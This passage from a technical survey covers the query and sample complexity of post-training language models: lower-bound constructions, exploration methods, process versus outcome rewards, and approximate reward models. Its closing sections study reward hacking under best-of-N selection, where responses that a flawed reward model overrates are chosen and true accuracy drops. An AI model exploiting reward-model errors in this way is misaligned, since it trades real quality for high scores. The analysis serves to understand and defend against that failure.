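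The result is surprising because, for the same family, a learner can efficiently find a reward function that fits past rewards, and fitting the data is the standard way to learn in classification. Fitting is not enough here because a function that fits the past rewards can have its maximum in the wrong place, and the learner still has to work out which query to make next.

Amin and colleagues give an older example based on cryptography. It uses two large primes and a secret number z. Querying one set of inputs reveals the binary digits of the primes' product, and querying another reveals the digits of the remainder when z² is divided by that product. The best response is item z in a much longer list, where every other item earns 0. If the product and the remainder each have 2,048 binary digits, 4,096 queries reveal both.

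These values leave only a few candidates for z. For example, if the product is 77 and the remainder is 15, the candidates below 77 are 13, 20, 57 and 64. A learner with unlimited computing time could find and test them all. In general, though, finding them is as hard as factoring the product, and no known method for ordinary computers can do this efficiently for large primes. A learner without the factors can still search the list directly, but this takes exponentially many queries.

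### When the learner has to sample the features

So far the learner has known every response's features in advance. Foster and colleagues consider a learner that can discover them only by sampling responses. A rare high-reward response can then still take many queries to find, even if the reward is exactly linear and noise-free.

Their learner works with the policies

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β),

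where θ has length at most 1. If the reward is linear with weights θ, then π_θ is the best KL-penalised policy. The class also covers a language model whose layers are all frozen except the last. In a sampling query, the learner chooses any θ and receives a response from π_θ along with its features. In a reward query, it names any response and receives the exact reward.

The previous section gave their lower bound for large d. The full theorem concerns learners that come within 1/4 of the best objective with probability at least 3/4. With Y possible responses, such a learner must make at least Y/8 reward queries or a number of sampling queries of order

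min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C*},

where C* is a limit on the coverage coefficient.

The construction needs only one prompt. The base policy usually outputs a common response that earns 0. The proof draws a target uniformly from the other Y − 1 responses. The base policy outputs this target, which earns 1, with probability p and never outputs the rest. The target's feature vector is a random direction θ*, and every other response has a feature vector of zero, so the reward is exactly ⟨θ*, φ(y)⟩. Foster and colleagues set p to the larger of 1/C* and exp(−1/(2β)). This is far above the break-even probability of exp(−1/β) from the previous section, and the best policy has an objective of at least 1/2.

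The proof compares the learner's actual run with a blank run, in which every reward query returns 0 and every sampling query returns the common response. The blank run does not depend on the target or its direction, so the policy the learner returns has an average probability of at most 1/(Y − 1) of producing the target. To come within 1/4 of the best objective, the policy would have to produce the target at least a quarter of the time, which is unlikely when Y is large.

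The two runs differ only if some query reveals the target, and either kind of query is unlikely to do so:

- A reward query names the target with probability at most 1/(Y − 1).
- A sampling query with weights θ multiplies the target's weight by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β). If the inner product is at most β, this factor is at most e, so the query returns the target with probability of order p. By the bound for random directions, the inner product exceeds β with probability at most exp(−β²d/2).

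The sum of these probabilities over all queries bounds the chance that the actual run differs from the blank one. If the learner makes fewer than Y/8 reward queries and too few sampling queries, it succeeds with probability less than 3/4. As in the counting proof, adapting to earlier feedback does not help.

For example, if β = 0.05 and d = 8,000, then β²d/2 and 1/(2β) both equal 10, and exp(10) is about 22,000. If C* is at least this large, the base policy produces the target once in about 22,000 draws, while the best policy produces it more than 99.99% of the time. With a trillion possible responses, a learner must therefore submit at least 125 billion of them by name or make on the order of 22,000 sampling queries.

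"Of order" omits a constant, which can be calculated for this simple example. Averaged over all possible directions θ*, a sampling query returns the target with probability at most about p × exp(1/(2dβ²)). The extra factor here is only 1.025, so changing θ without knowing θ* hardly helps. If Y is very large, a learner that makes fewer than Y/8 reward queries needs at least about 13,400 sampling queries. Drawing from the base policy until the target appears takes about 30,500 queries for a three-quarters chance of success, so the number required lies between these two figures.

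The same calculation shows that the theorem requires more features than necessary. With 100 features at β = 0.05, the term exp(β²d/2) is 1.13 and the theorem's bound is trivial, but averaging over directions still gives a lower bound of about 1,900 sampling queries. With ten features, the averaged bound is trivial too, and a learner can find a useful θ by trying random ones.

### Why the proof counts samples

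The difficulty in this construction is getting the model to produce the informative response, which a count of reward queries doesn't measure. A learner with a table of all the features could pick out the one response whose features are not zero and submit it, so it would need only one reward query, whatever the values of Y, d and β. The structure that makes rewards easy to learn therefore rules out a large lower bound on the number of reward queries for learners that know the features.

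XPO was the earlier example of a method that needs few labels but may take a long time to run. In each round, it draws one response from its current policy and one from the base policy, and obtains feedback on both. It then chooses the θ that minimises

DPO loss + α × Σ log π_θ(y),

where α is positive and the sum covers the responses drawn from the base policy so far. The DPO loss keeps the policy consistent with the feedback. The added term pushes probability away from what the base policy usually produces.

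The previous section's formula for the best penalised policy explains why this encourages useful exploration. If a policy is optimal under a guessed reward function, β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) equals the guessed reward minus β log Z, where β log Z is the best objective attainable under that guess. Averaging over responses from the base policy gives the base policy's average guessed reward minus the best attainable objective. XPO keeps this average low, which favours the guesses under which training would improve most on the base policy, provided they fit the data.

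When the judge gives scores, XPO needs on the order of d² log(1/δ)/ε² reward queries, apart from a factor that depends on the reward range. Here ε is the permitted shortfall and δ is the probability of failure. The number of queries does not depend on the coverage coefficient. When the judge compares responses instead, the number also depends exponentially on the reward range, as described earlier.

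This guarantee improves on drawing from the base policy only if coverage is very poor. With 8,000 features and ε = 1/4, d²/ε² is about a billion queries, whereas drawing from the base policy finds the target in about 22,000 attempts. With a million features and β = 0.01, the guarantee is about 1.6 × 10¹³ queries, but the target may appear only once in 5 × 10²¹ draws.

The obstacle is the calculation between rounds. The quantity Z is an average over everything the base policy can produce, and a rare response with a high guessed reward can dominate it. A small sample will probably miss that response. Xie and colleagues left open whether XPO's optimisation problem can be solved efficiently. Foster and colleagues prove that in general it cannot, assuming the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for randomised algorithms.

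Their result covers every *proper* learner, one that draws each response it submits from some policy π_θ in the class, including online DPO. No proper learner can use polynomially many reward queries and also run in polynomial time, even if "polynomial" allows powers of exp(1/β), which is at least as large as the coverage coefficient. The proof turns the clauses of a logical formula into responses and hides a true/false assignment in the reward's weights. Almost every policy in the class produces an uninformative response nearly all the time. To draw a useful one, the learner must find weights that satisfy a large share of the clauses, which is itself a hard logic problem.

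### Filtering samples before asking the judge

Foster and colleagues avoid this obstacle with SpannerSampling, which draws many responses from the base policy but queries the rewards of only a few. It begins by sampling pairs of responses and comparing their features. If the difference points in a direction that earlier pairs do not cover well, the learner queries both rewards and keeps the pair. Otherwise, it discards the pair without querying either reward. The number of features and the required accuracy limit how many pairs it can keep, however many it samples.

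In the construction with β = 0.05, nearly every pair contains the common response twice, so the features do not differ and the learner makes no reward queries. The learner draws about 11,000 pairs on average before one contains the target. The target's features are new, so the learner queries both rewards and finds the target. The search uses two reward queries and, on average, about 22,000 sampling queries.

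For general problems, a further phase fits the reward's weights to the collected data and repeatedly submits new responses. The learner draws candidates from the base policy and accepts each with a probability that rises with its predicted reward. This imitates a trained policy using roughly C base-policy samples per response, where C is the coverage coefficient. The learner sets a prediction to zero if it depends on a direction that the kept pairs do not cover. Without this rule, an unfounded high prediction could make acceptance much rarer, so each response would need many more samples. The resulting policies fall outside the class π_θ, so SpannerSampling is not proper and the hardness result does not apply.

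For rewards between 0 and 1, and apart from logarithmic factors, the guarantee is

- reward queries: d²/(β × min{ε, β})
- sampling queries: C/β² times the square of the number of reward queries.

The number of reward queries does not depend on the coverage C, and the number of sampling queries grows in proportion to it. The lower bound shows that this growth is unavoidable in some cases. The other factors are very large. With d = 8,000, β = 0.05, ε = 1/4 and C = 22,000, the theorem's formulas give about 26 billion reward queries and 6 × 10²⁷ sampling queries, far too many to serve as a practical estimate. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on the quantities other than C can be improved.

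Even after training, the method's final policy generates responses by filtering samples from the base policy, so one response can take on the order of C attempts. In the example, a user would wait for about 22,000 samples per answer unless the developer trained another model to imitate the filtered responses.

The lower bound depends on what information the learner gets from the model. In Foster and colleagues' framework, a sampling query returns a response and its features but not its probability. They acknowledge that seeing probabilities could give the learner more information and make such bounds harder to prove. Developers who run their own models can usually read the probability of every next token, and they can stop a response partway and continue it differently.

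## Long responses built one token at a time

Because language models generate responses token by token, a learner can sometimes check or change the beginning of a response before the rest is generated. A combination lock illustrates how many attempts this can save. The lock has H dials with K positions each and opens only when every dial is right, so the counting proof applies with N = K^H. For six dials with ten positions each, N is a million, and finding the combination takes about 500,000 attempts on average.

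Now suppose the lock clicks whenever the next dial in order reaches its right position. The lock has as many combinations as before, but the learner can set the dials one at a time, which takes at most K·H = 60 trials and 33 on average.

Reinforcement-learning theorists have used such problems since at least the early 1990s. In 1993, Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons analysed a chain of states in which one action moves the learner forward and another sends it back to the start. Later papers call these problems combination locks. A learner that acts at random takes exponentially many steps to reach the end of the chain, but one that remembers which action moved it forward gets there quickly, because reaching a new state shows that the action was right. A learner that works with a language model can also see the tokens of its prefix, but it can't necessarily tell from them whether the prefix is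 right.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) works out the same example for a model that generates binary tokens uniformly at random. If only one string of 20 tokens is acceptable, generating whole strings until it appears takes about 21 million token samples on average. The paper's alternative uses a *process verifier*, which accepts a prefix if it can be continued into an acceptable response. The learner resamples each token until the verifier accepts the prefix so far, and generating the whole string this way takes 40 token samples on average.

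### Returning to a prefix

The model's next-token probabilities can also reveal whether a prefix is correct so far. Rege constructs a family in which each model has a hidden path of H tokens. While a prefix follows the path, the model gives the next token on the path a probability of p₊ and each of the other K − 1 tokens a smaller, equal probability. After one wrong token, every later token is uniformly random. The family is meant to represent a fragile chain of reasoning, in which the model's probabilities provide no useful guidance after a mistake.

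There is no reward yet, and the learner only has to identify the path from sampling queries. Suppose it already knows that the model is one of two candidates whose paths share their first H − 1 tokens and differ in the last. The two models behave identically except immediately after those shared tokens. A response generated from the start gets that far with probability p₊^(H−1), so after q responses the learner can tell the models apart with an average success rate of at most

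1/2 + ½ · q · p₊^(H−1).

A two-thirds success rate therefore takes at least 1/(3·p₊^(H−1)) responses. With p₊ = 0.9 and H = 401, this is about 7 × 10¹⁷.

A learner that can build a prefix one token at a time and query the model from that prefix can follow the 400 known tokens and then sample the next one. With ten possible tokens, this single sample identifies the right model 94% of the time, so the task takes 401 token samples.

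Even if the learner knows nothing about the path, it can recover the whole of it in this way. It samples the first token m times, keeps the most common result, and repeats the process from the longer prefix. If Δ is the difference in probability between the right token and each wrong one, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a given wrong token appears at least as often as the right one to exp(−mΔ²/2). There are K − 1 wrong tokens at each of H steps, so a failure probability of at most δ requires

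m = (2/Δ²) · ln(H(K − 1)/δ),

rounded up. For the same example with K = 10 and δ = 0.05, m is 29 and the total is 11,629 token samples. For fixed K, p₊ and δ, this total grows in proportion to H log H.

The table varies p₊ while holding the other numbers fixed.

| Probability of the right token, p₊ | Fresh responses needed, at least | Token samples that are enough when returning to prefixes |
|---|---|---|
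| 0.8 | 2 × 10³⁸ | 14,837 |
| 0.9 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 11,629 |
| 0.95 | 270 million | 10,426 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9,223 |

The middle column counts whole responses of 401 tokens and covers only the easier task of choosing between two known models, so the comparison understates the gap in the first three rows. The last row shows hardly any barrier, because a model that is right 99% of the time at each step completes the path in 1.8% of its responses, and a learner could find it by generating a few hundred. Small changes in accuracy per token can therefore determine whether a long response is practically impossible or just uncommon.

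### Why log-probabilities along a response do not help

Many commercial interfaces return the log-probability of each generated token, and some also list the most likely alternatives. Rege proves that the lower bound stays the same even if each fresh response comes with the full next-token distribution at every prefix it passed through. This holds even though a probability of 0.9 is easy to distinguish from the uniform 0.1.

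The proof compares two models that differ only at certain prefixes. If a response never passes through those prefixes, both models generate it with the same probability and have the same next-token distribution at each step, so extra detail about that response cannot help the learner tell the models apart. The total information the learner gets therefore depends on how often responses reach one of those prefixes, whatever else the interface returns.

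With p₊ = 0.9, a response follows the path for nine tokens on average. The log-probabilities may show clearly that those nine tokens were right, but the next response starts from the first token and has to get them right again.

Log-probabilities become much more useful if the learner can choose which responses to score. Developers with access to a model's weights can compute the total log-probability of any response. To find the next token on the path, the learner scores K responses that share the known prefix, differ in the next token, and then end with the same arbitrary tokens. The right token always gives the highest score. Finding the whole path takes K·H scores, or 4,010 in the example.

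A learner that can choose its prefixes may also see too little at each one. In a second family, Rege makes the most likely next token the same at every prefix and encodes the hidden structure in the second most likely token. A learner that sees only the most likely token learns nothing about that structure, however many prefixes it visits, but one that samples tokens or reads their probabilities can recover it.

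### A single reward at the end of the path

Rege's post-training theorem adds a reward and a KL penalty. On one difficult prompt, the rewarded response consists of D opening tokens that the learner knows, L hidden tokens, and a last token with two possible values. The base policy favours the correct opening and hidden tokens, then samples the last token uniformly. There are N = 2K^L possible targets, and only the true one earns a reward. On every other prompt, all responses earn 0.

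Suppose the learner generates at most q_g responses from the start and makes at most q_r reward queries, in any order. For some target, the probability that its final policy comes close to the best penalised policy is at most

q_g · p₊^D + q_r/N + 4/(N − q_r).

The first term is the chance that at least one generated response gets through the opening. Until that happens, the responses have the same distribution whichever tokens are hidden. The second term is the chance that a reward query hits the target by luck, as in the counting proof.

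The last term covers the policy the learner returns after finding nothing. At least N − q_r targets are then still possible and equally likely, so by Markov's inequality, as before, the chance that the policy gives the true target a probability above 1/4 is at most 4/(N − q_r). A policy that gives the target a probability of at most 1/4 falls short of the best objective by more than β/4 on the difficult prompt.

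For p₊ = 0.9, K = 10, D = 400 and L = 12, there are two trillion possible targets. A learner that generates a quadrillion responses and makes a billion reward queries succeeds with probability at most 0.1%. A learner that can return to prefixes uses 401 token samples to get through the opening and 240 more to recover the hidden tokens. It then determines the last token with one reward query, and the procedure succeeds at least 95% of the time.

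The proof sets the reward slightly above the break-even level, so the best policy outputs the target 80% of the time and gains 1.6β on the difficult prompt. At β = 0.02, the reward is 0.94 and the gain is 0.03. The small gain is not a serious weakness, because a larger reward would increase it without making the target easier to find. The restriction on access is more artificial, since the first learner knows the opening but cannot give it to the model. A developer who runs the model can give it the opening, but a training program that generates every response from the prompt alone has the same restriction as the first learner.

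Prefix access works here because the base policy already prefers the hidden tokens. If the policy chose tokens uniformly, returning to a prefix would reveal nothing about the hidden ones, and the learner would have to search through the N targets with reward queries.

### A model that gives no hint before the last token

Botta and colleagues construct a model in which prefix access does not help. The model generates H binary tokens, and the learner has to find a response that the model could produce and that has an even number of 1s. The first H − 1 tokens are uniformly random. The last token makes the number of 1s odd, except after one hidden prefix, where it makes it even.

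The learner may query any prefix. If the prefix is shorter than H − 1 tokens, the reply is a coin flip. If it has H − 1 tokens, the reply shows only whether it is the hidden prefix. This is the needle family with 2^(H−1) candidates, except that the unknown is now the model's behaviour instead of the judge's. The theorem's lower bound of 2^(H−1) expected queries is too large by a constant factor, because a learner that tests the prefixes in random order without repeats needs only about half that many on average, as in the counting proof.

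The process verifier defined earlier would not help either. It accepts a prefix if some continuation has an even number of 1s, and every prefix shorter than H tokens has such a continuation. To be useful, the verifier would also have to account for which continuations the model can generate.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An *outcome reward* evaluates only the finished response, while a *process reward* also evaluates the steps. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compare the two in a setting simple enough to prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is H tokens long. Fixed features describe each token in its context, and training adjusts only the weights on these features, as if all but the last layer of a language model were frozen. Each feature vector has length at most 1. The setting assumes that some weight vector of length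 1 gives the correct next token a score at least γ higher than any other token, provided all earlier tokens are correct. A larger margin γ makes the task easier to learn.

With outcome rewards, the number of queries depends on how the base policy does on its worst prompts. Let Q(ε) be its ε-quantile: on roughly a fraction ε of prompts, the base policy's probability of producing the correct response is at or below this value. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best method in the paper reaches an average error of ε with

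(min{1/Q(ε), K^H} + 1/ε)/γ²

reward queries. For each training prompt, the method first submits a response from the current policy. Only if that fails does it search, drawing half of its samples from the base policy and half uniformly. The margin limits the number of failures to about 1/γ², so the learner needs the long search on only that many prompts.

Suppose K = 10, H = 12, and the base policy is right 1% of the time on 90% of prompts and no better than random guessing on the rest. Reaching an error of 20% takes about 105/γ² reward queries, because the learner can ignore the hard prompts. Reaching 5% takes about 10¹²/γ² queries, because the learner can no longer ignore all of them. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this jump the base-model barrier. They prove that no learner can avoid it for base policies of this kind, given suitable features and a small enough margin.

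Better pre-training lowers the error but does not remove the barrier. In the worst case, a model trained on n correct responses has an error of about 1/(γ²n), and it may do no better than guess on the prompts it still gets wrong. The paper shows that this holds for every training algorithm that produces a model of this kind. Outcome rewards then improve the model little unless the learner can search through K^H responses.

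Process rewards remove the exponential term. The judge now accepts a prefix only if it matches the beginning of the correct response. When the current policy fails, the learner builds a new response token by token, resampling each one until the judge accepts it. The bound becomes

(H · min{1/Q_token(ε), K} + 1/ε)/γ²,

where Q_token is defined like Q but uses the base policy's probability for the single right token that it finds hardest in each response. In the example, an error of 5% now takes at most about 140/γ² reward queries instead of 10¹²/γ².

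The judge's replies effectively give the learner the correct response, which it then trains on as an ordinary labelled example. If developers already have correct responses, supervised training needs only about 1/(γ²ε) of them, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu acknowledge that their combination of pre-training and process rewards does not improve on this. Process rewards are most useful when nobody has written a correct response but a judge can still recognise the beginning of one. Such judging is harder than the assumption of a single correct response suggests, because a real proof can begin in many ways and a judge that accepts only one would reject good proofs.

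Their experiments on a synthetic task show the same pattern. On prompts where the base policy's chance of success was close to zero, training with process rewards raised that chance, but training with outcome rewards did not. They also used 500 mathematics problems to estimate Q for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after post-training. Post-training raised the estimates for large ε, but below a certain ε the estimates were zero both before and after. With a limited number of samples, an estimate can be zero even when the true probability is small but positive.

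### Coverage one token at a time

Foster and colleagues prove that outcome rewards do not always lead to an exponential search. Their result uses *token-level coverage*, the largest ratio between the best policy's probability and the base policy's for any single next token. If the base policy gives each correct token a probability of one half and the best policy always chooses it, this ratio is 2. The ratios multiply along the response, so the coverage coefficient for a whole response of H tokens is 2^H.

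The algorithm learns how to choose the last token first, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. Along the way, it collects a limited set of prefixes with informative features and samples continuations from them. The judge sees only finished responses. The number of reward queries is polynomial in the response length, the number of features and the required accuracy. The number of sampling queries also depends polynomially on the token-level coverage.

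This theorem is compatible with the exponential search that the combination lock requires, even though a lock with two choices per dial (K = 2) has a token-level coverage of at most 2. The theorem assumes that, at every step, the best penalised policy reweights the base policy's tokens using a linear function of d known features. In a lock with H binary dials, the best choice for the last dial depends on whether all the earlier dials are right, and any of their 2^(H−1) settings could be the right one. Expressing every case therefore takes at least 2^(H−1) features, or 524,288 for 20 dials. With d that large, the polynomial guarantee is no better than exponential search.

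The assumption about the policy is also stronger than assuming a linear reward. Foster and colleagues show that even if the reward is a sum of linear terms, one for each token, the best policy may not have the required form. This is because a good choice of token depends on the average value of everything that could follow, which need not be linear in the features. They describe the theorem as a proof of concept because its polynomial factors are much worse than those of their earlier algorithm. But the bounds do not depend on the number of possible tokens, so a step can be a whole lemma in a proof, which leaves the learner fewer steps.

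### Search with an approximate reward model

Developers rarely have a perfect judge of prefixes, so they train reward models to score unfinished responses. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) studies how accurate these models must be. The task is to sample each response with probability proportional to its probability under the base policy times a weight for its quality. The best KL-penalised policy has this form, with exp(r/β) as the weight.

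The ideal score for a prefix is the average weight of its completions under the base policy. This score equals the average ideal score of the prefix's one-step continuations. An approximate reward model has a *Bellman error* of at most ε if, at every prefix, the model's score for the prefix and its average score for the one-step continuations differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε.

Zhu and Lu prove that any method that samples reasonably accurately on all such problems takes time of at least order (1 + ε)^(2H/3) in the worst case. The proof is another needle argument, in which the needle is a hidden prefix covering the first two-thirds of the response. The prefix is chosen uniformly at random, and most of the desired probability lies on responses that begin with it. The theorem assumes that the method can output only responses whose prefixes it has queried. If the only constraint on the reward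 model is a limit L on how much scores can change in one step, the bound is of order L^(2H/3).

For 300 steps, (1 + ε)^(2H/3) is about 190 million at ε = 0.1 but only about 7 at ε = 0.01, so the permitted error per step must shrink roughly as 1/H as responses get longer.

When the error is that small, a method called sequential Monte Carlo avoids the exponential running time. It extends many partial responses in parallel, and at each step it copies the ones with promising scores and drops others. Zhu and Lu prove that it runs in time polynomial in H if ε is at most of order 1/H. The guarantee is still far from practical. It requires about 38 million partial responses at once for 300 steps, ε = 1/300, scores that change by at most a factor of 2 per step and a permitted sampling error of 0.1.

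A method that takes less computation builds a single response and uses the scores to choose each step. The errors add up, and after t steps the probability of any outcome is off by at most 2tε. At ε = 0.001, this bound reaches 0.6 after 300 steps, which allows very poor sampling but doesn't show that it happens. Zhu and Lu also give a correction that repeatedly generates complete responses and accepts or rejects each one. If ε is of order 1/H, this brings the sampling error as low as desired in polynomial time.

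### When step-level signals are costly or misleading

A perfect process verifier can be as hard to compute as the original problem. Botta and colleagues give the example of choosing some of H numbers that add up to a given total. Checking a finished choice takes simple addition, but finding a correct one is NP-hard, even with a model that can generate every possible choice. After a partial choice, a process verifier would have to determine whether the remaining numbers can make up the difference, which is the same kind of problem. A learner with such a verifier could find a solution in at most 2H checks, so a fast verifier would give a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

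Developers can instead estimate the value of a prefix by completing it many times and judging the results. This works if the completions succeed reasonably often. In the six-dial lock with a uniform base policy, the right first digit leads to the full combination in one of every 100,000 completions on average, and a wrong one never does. Testing all ten digits would take about a million completions, as many as it takes on average to open the lock by random guessing. The first success would also reveal the entire combination, so the estimate would come too late to guide the search.

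Occasional mistakes by a verifier matter more in long responses. Suppose the verifier always accepts the right token but also accepts a wrong one with probability 1 in 1,000. A learner that tries ten possible tokens in random order at each of 401 steps checks an average of 4.5 wrong tokens per step before reaching the right one, so it has only a 16% chance of completing the response without a false acceptance. However, if the verifier then rejects nearly every continuation of the faulty prefix, the learner can infer that an earlier token was wrong and go back.

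Botta and colleagues test a form of this backtracking. When the verifier rejects a prefix, the program erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most likely choices and resumes sampling, up to a limited number of times. They trained a small model to generate balanced brackets, then trained a simple verifier on 792 correct and faulty strings. From prefixes where the model had made a mistake, the model completed 33% of strings correctly without the verifier and 92% with up to four backtracks of six tokens each. On 10,000 prompts that differed from the training data, backtracking reduced errors from 240 to 179 under a standard sampling method. The remaining errors show that verifying unfamiliar prefixes is harder than the idealised theory suggests.

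They also asked CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter code model, to write tests for a simple Python function. With a trained verifier, 71.4% of the requested tests were both correct and distinct, compared with 66.0% for the best ordinary sampling method and 66.3% for backtracking at random. The standard error of the ordinary method's result was about four percentage points, so this is only weak evidence of an improvement. The verifier classified 96% of held-out prefixes correctly.

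Even a perfect verifier can change how often the model produces each acceptable response. Suppose the model generates binary tokens uniformly and every string with at least one 0 is acceptable. The verifier accepts every incomplete string and rejects a complete one only if it is all 1s, in which case the learner resamples the last token until it is 0. As a result, the string of 1s that ends in a single 0 appears twice as often as any other acceptable string. A learner that needs only one correct response can ignore this, but one that aims for the best KL-penalised policy must also correct the proportions.

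## Learned reward models and many prompts

The judge in the earlier sections answers every query with the true reward or a noisy version of it. In preference learning, annotators usually stop labelling long before training ends, and a reward model fitted to their labels replaces the judge. The learner can query this model any number of times, but the model's outputs are predictions, which may be wrong for responses unlike any in the labelled data.

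### Two rewards behind the same labels

Suppose ordinary responses to a prompt earn 1/2 and nobody has labelled response u. In one world u earns 1, and in another it earns 0. Every other response earns the same reward in both worlds, so the annotators' labels have the same distribution in both. The same labels lead to the same reward model and the same final policy, which gives u some probability w. In the first world, the best policy always outputs u, and the learned policy falls short of it by (1 − w)/2. In the second, the best policy avoids u, and the shortfall is w/2. The two shortfalls add up to 1/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. This holds for every way of fitting the reward model and optimising against it.

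A rare target is likely to be missing from the labels. If the base policy produces the target once in a million draws and annotators compare 100,000 pairs of its responses, the target has about an 18% chance of appearing among those 200,000 responses. Otherwise, the labels contain no direct evidence about its reward. It takes about 1.5 million pairs to have a 95% chance of including the target at least once, and if it appears only once, it may still lose that comparison under the Bradley–Terry model.

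Querying the reward model does not fill this gap. If a learner drew a billion responses and scored them all, the target would appear about 1,000 times, but the model would give it the same score each time, extrapolated from labels on other responses.

The extrapolation can be right. For example, if rewards are exactly linear in known features, labels on enough other responses determine the target's reward, so only one of the two worlds is possible. The two-worlds argument applies only if both worlds are consistent with everything the learner knows. A reward model built from a language model already encodes a good deal of knowledge, and it may give a correct proof a high reward even if no annotator has seen a proof of that kind. The argument doesn't show how often this happens.

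### Poor responses with high scores

A reward model can also overrate a poor response. This matters most for *best-of-N* selection, a common method that draws n responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. (We write n for the number of draws because N elsewhere is the number of possible responses.) Suppose the reward model gives its highest score to a worthless response that the base policy produces once in a million draws. Best-of-N returns that response whenever it is drawn, which happens 1% of the time with 10,000 draws and 95% of the time with 3 million.

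Such an error barely changes the results of ordinary tests. If this one score is too high by 1 and all the others are exact, the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses is one millionth.

Wider search can raise the true reward as well as lower it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possibilities as selection becomes stronger: the true reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The outcome depends on which rare responses the reward model scores highest. Suppose ordinary responses have a true reward of 1/2, a decoy with base probability 1 in 10,000 has a reward of 0, and a target with base probability 1 in a million has a reward of 1. The reward model ranks the target first and the decoy second. With a single draw, the average true reward is about 0.5. With 30,000 draws, the sample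 contains the decoy 95% of the time but the target only 3%, so the average drops to 0.05. With 3 million draws, the target nearly always appears, so the average rises to 0.95. If the model ranked the decoy above the target, the average would fall towards 0 and stay there.

### How much a reward model's errors can cost

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive limits that apply to any selection method. Their learner can draw any number of responses from the base policy. It gets each response's base probability and reward-model score, but never its true reward. The reward model's mean squared error over the base policy's responses is ε². They compare the learner with a chosen policy π* that earns a high true reward.

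The limits depend on how well the base policy covers π*. The coverage coefficient used so far is the largest ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y), which Huang and colleagues call uniform coverage. They also define an average coverage, C, which is the mean of this ratio over responses drawn from π*. Suppose π* outputs one response 99.9% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, and the base policy gives them probabilities of 1/2 and one in a million. The largest ratio is 1,000, but the average is about 3. If π* always outputs a single target, the two measures are equal.

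For any selection method and any C of at least 16 that the base policy allows, Huang and colleagues prove that some true reward and reward model leave the method short of π* by at least

¼ √(C ε²).

A needle family gives a bound of the same form. The base policy's responses fall into C equally likely groups, and the reward model scores every response 0. The true reward is ε√C for one group, chosen at random, and 0 for the rest, so the model's mean squared error is (ε√C)²/C = ε². A policy that draws only from the rewarded group has an average coverage of C and an average reward of ε√C. The learner sees a score of 0 everywhere, so it picks the right group with probability 1/C. With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the rewarded group has a reward of 1 and the learner averages 0.0001. Extra queries to a judge would eventually find the rewarded group, but extra queries to the reward model don't help because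 it scores every response 0.

Best-of-N can fall further short than this limit requires. For rewards between 0 and 1, and apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its shortfall is at most

C/n + √(n ε²).

The first term shrinks as n grows because good responses become more likely to appear in the sample. The second term grows because selection can make any response, including an overrated one, up to n times as likely as under the base policy. The best choice of n brings the sum to about (Cε²)^(1/3). When C is small and ε = 0.001, that is about 0.01, ten times the general limit. Huang and colleagues show that for every n there is a problem with small C on which best-of-N does this badly. If uniform coverage is good, a well-chosen n reaches the general limit up to a logarithmic factor. This includes the single-target case, where the two kinds of coverage coincide.

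Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which charges for the square of the probability ratio. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's base probability by

max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where r̂(y) is the score and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm estimates λ from a sample. It then goes through responses from the base policy, accepts each with a probability proportional to this weight, and returns the first it accepts. More samples bring the output closer to this fixed policy, so they cannot push selection any further. With a suitable β, the guarantee matches the general limit up to a constant factor.

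The weight rises in proportion to the score instead of exponentially, which makes a large difference for rare responses. Suppose a one-in-a-million response has a score of 1, every other response has a score of 0, and β is 0.1. Under the χ² penalty, the rare response's probability can rise to 11 in a million, whereas under the KL penalty with the same β it would rise to 2.2%, as calculated earlier.

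This protection applies whether or not the response's score is accurate. If the reward model had correctly extrapolated a score of 1 for a rare target, InferenceTimePessimism would still output the target only 11 times in a million. A much smaller β would raise that rate, but it would also raise the rate for an overrated response.

### Measurements under heavy selection

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition-style problems (MATH), with the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the base policy. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and drew subsamples from them. The table gives the percentage improvement over the base policy's accuracy for best-of-N with 8,192 draws and for InferenceTimePessimism with at most that many.

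| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing among 8,192 answers to a GSM8K problem gave worse results than taking one answer at random. Across several base policies, accuracy with this reward model rose at first and then fell as more answers were drawn, while the selected answers' scores stayed high. The same amount of selection harmed accuracy much less with the larger reward models.

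The comparison between the two methods is less informative, because Huang and colleagues report pessimism at its best β but best-of-N at a fixed, very large n, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. They suggest that the gap is small because each answer is either right or wrong, which makes the two kinds of coverage equal for the best policy. The tests also cannot show how a reward model would score a correct answer that never appeared among the 20,000.

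Other experiments found similar results. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the rise and fall in performance as n grows to responses unfamiliar to the reward model, and reports that a form of pessimism kept performance improving. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that larger samples also favour candidates with over-optimistic scores in robot control. With 75 candidates, choosing at random but favouring high scores was only modestly better than always taking the top one.

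### Win rates instead of average rewards

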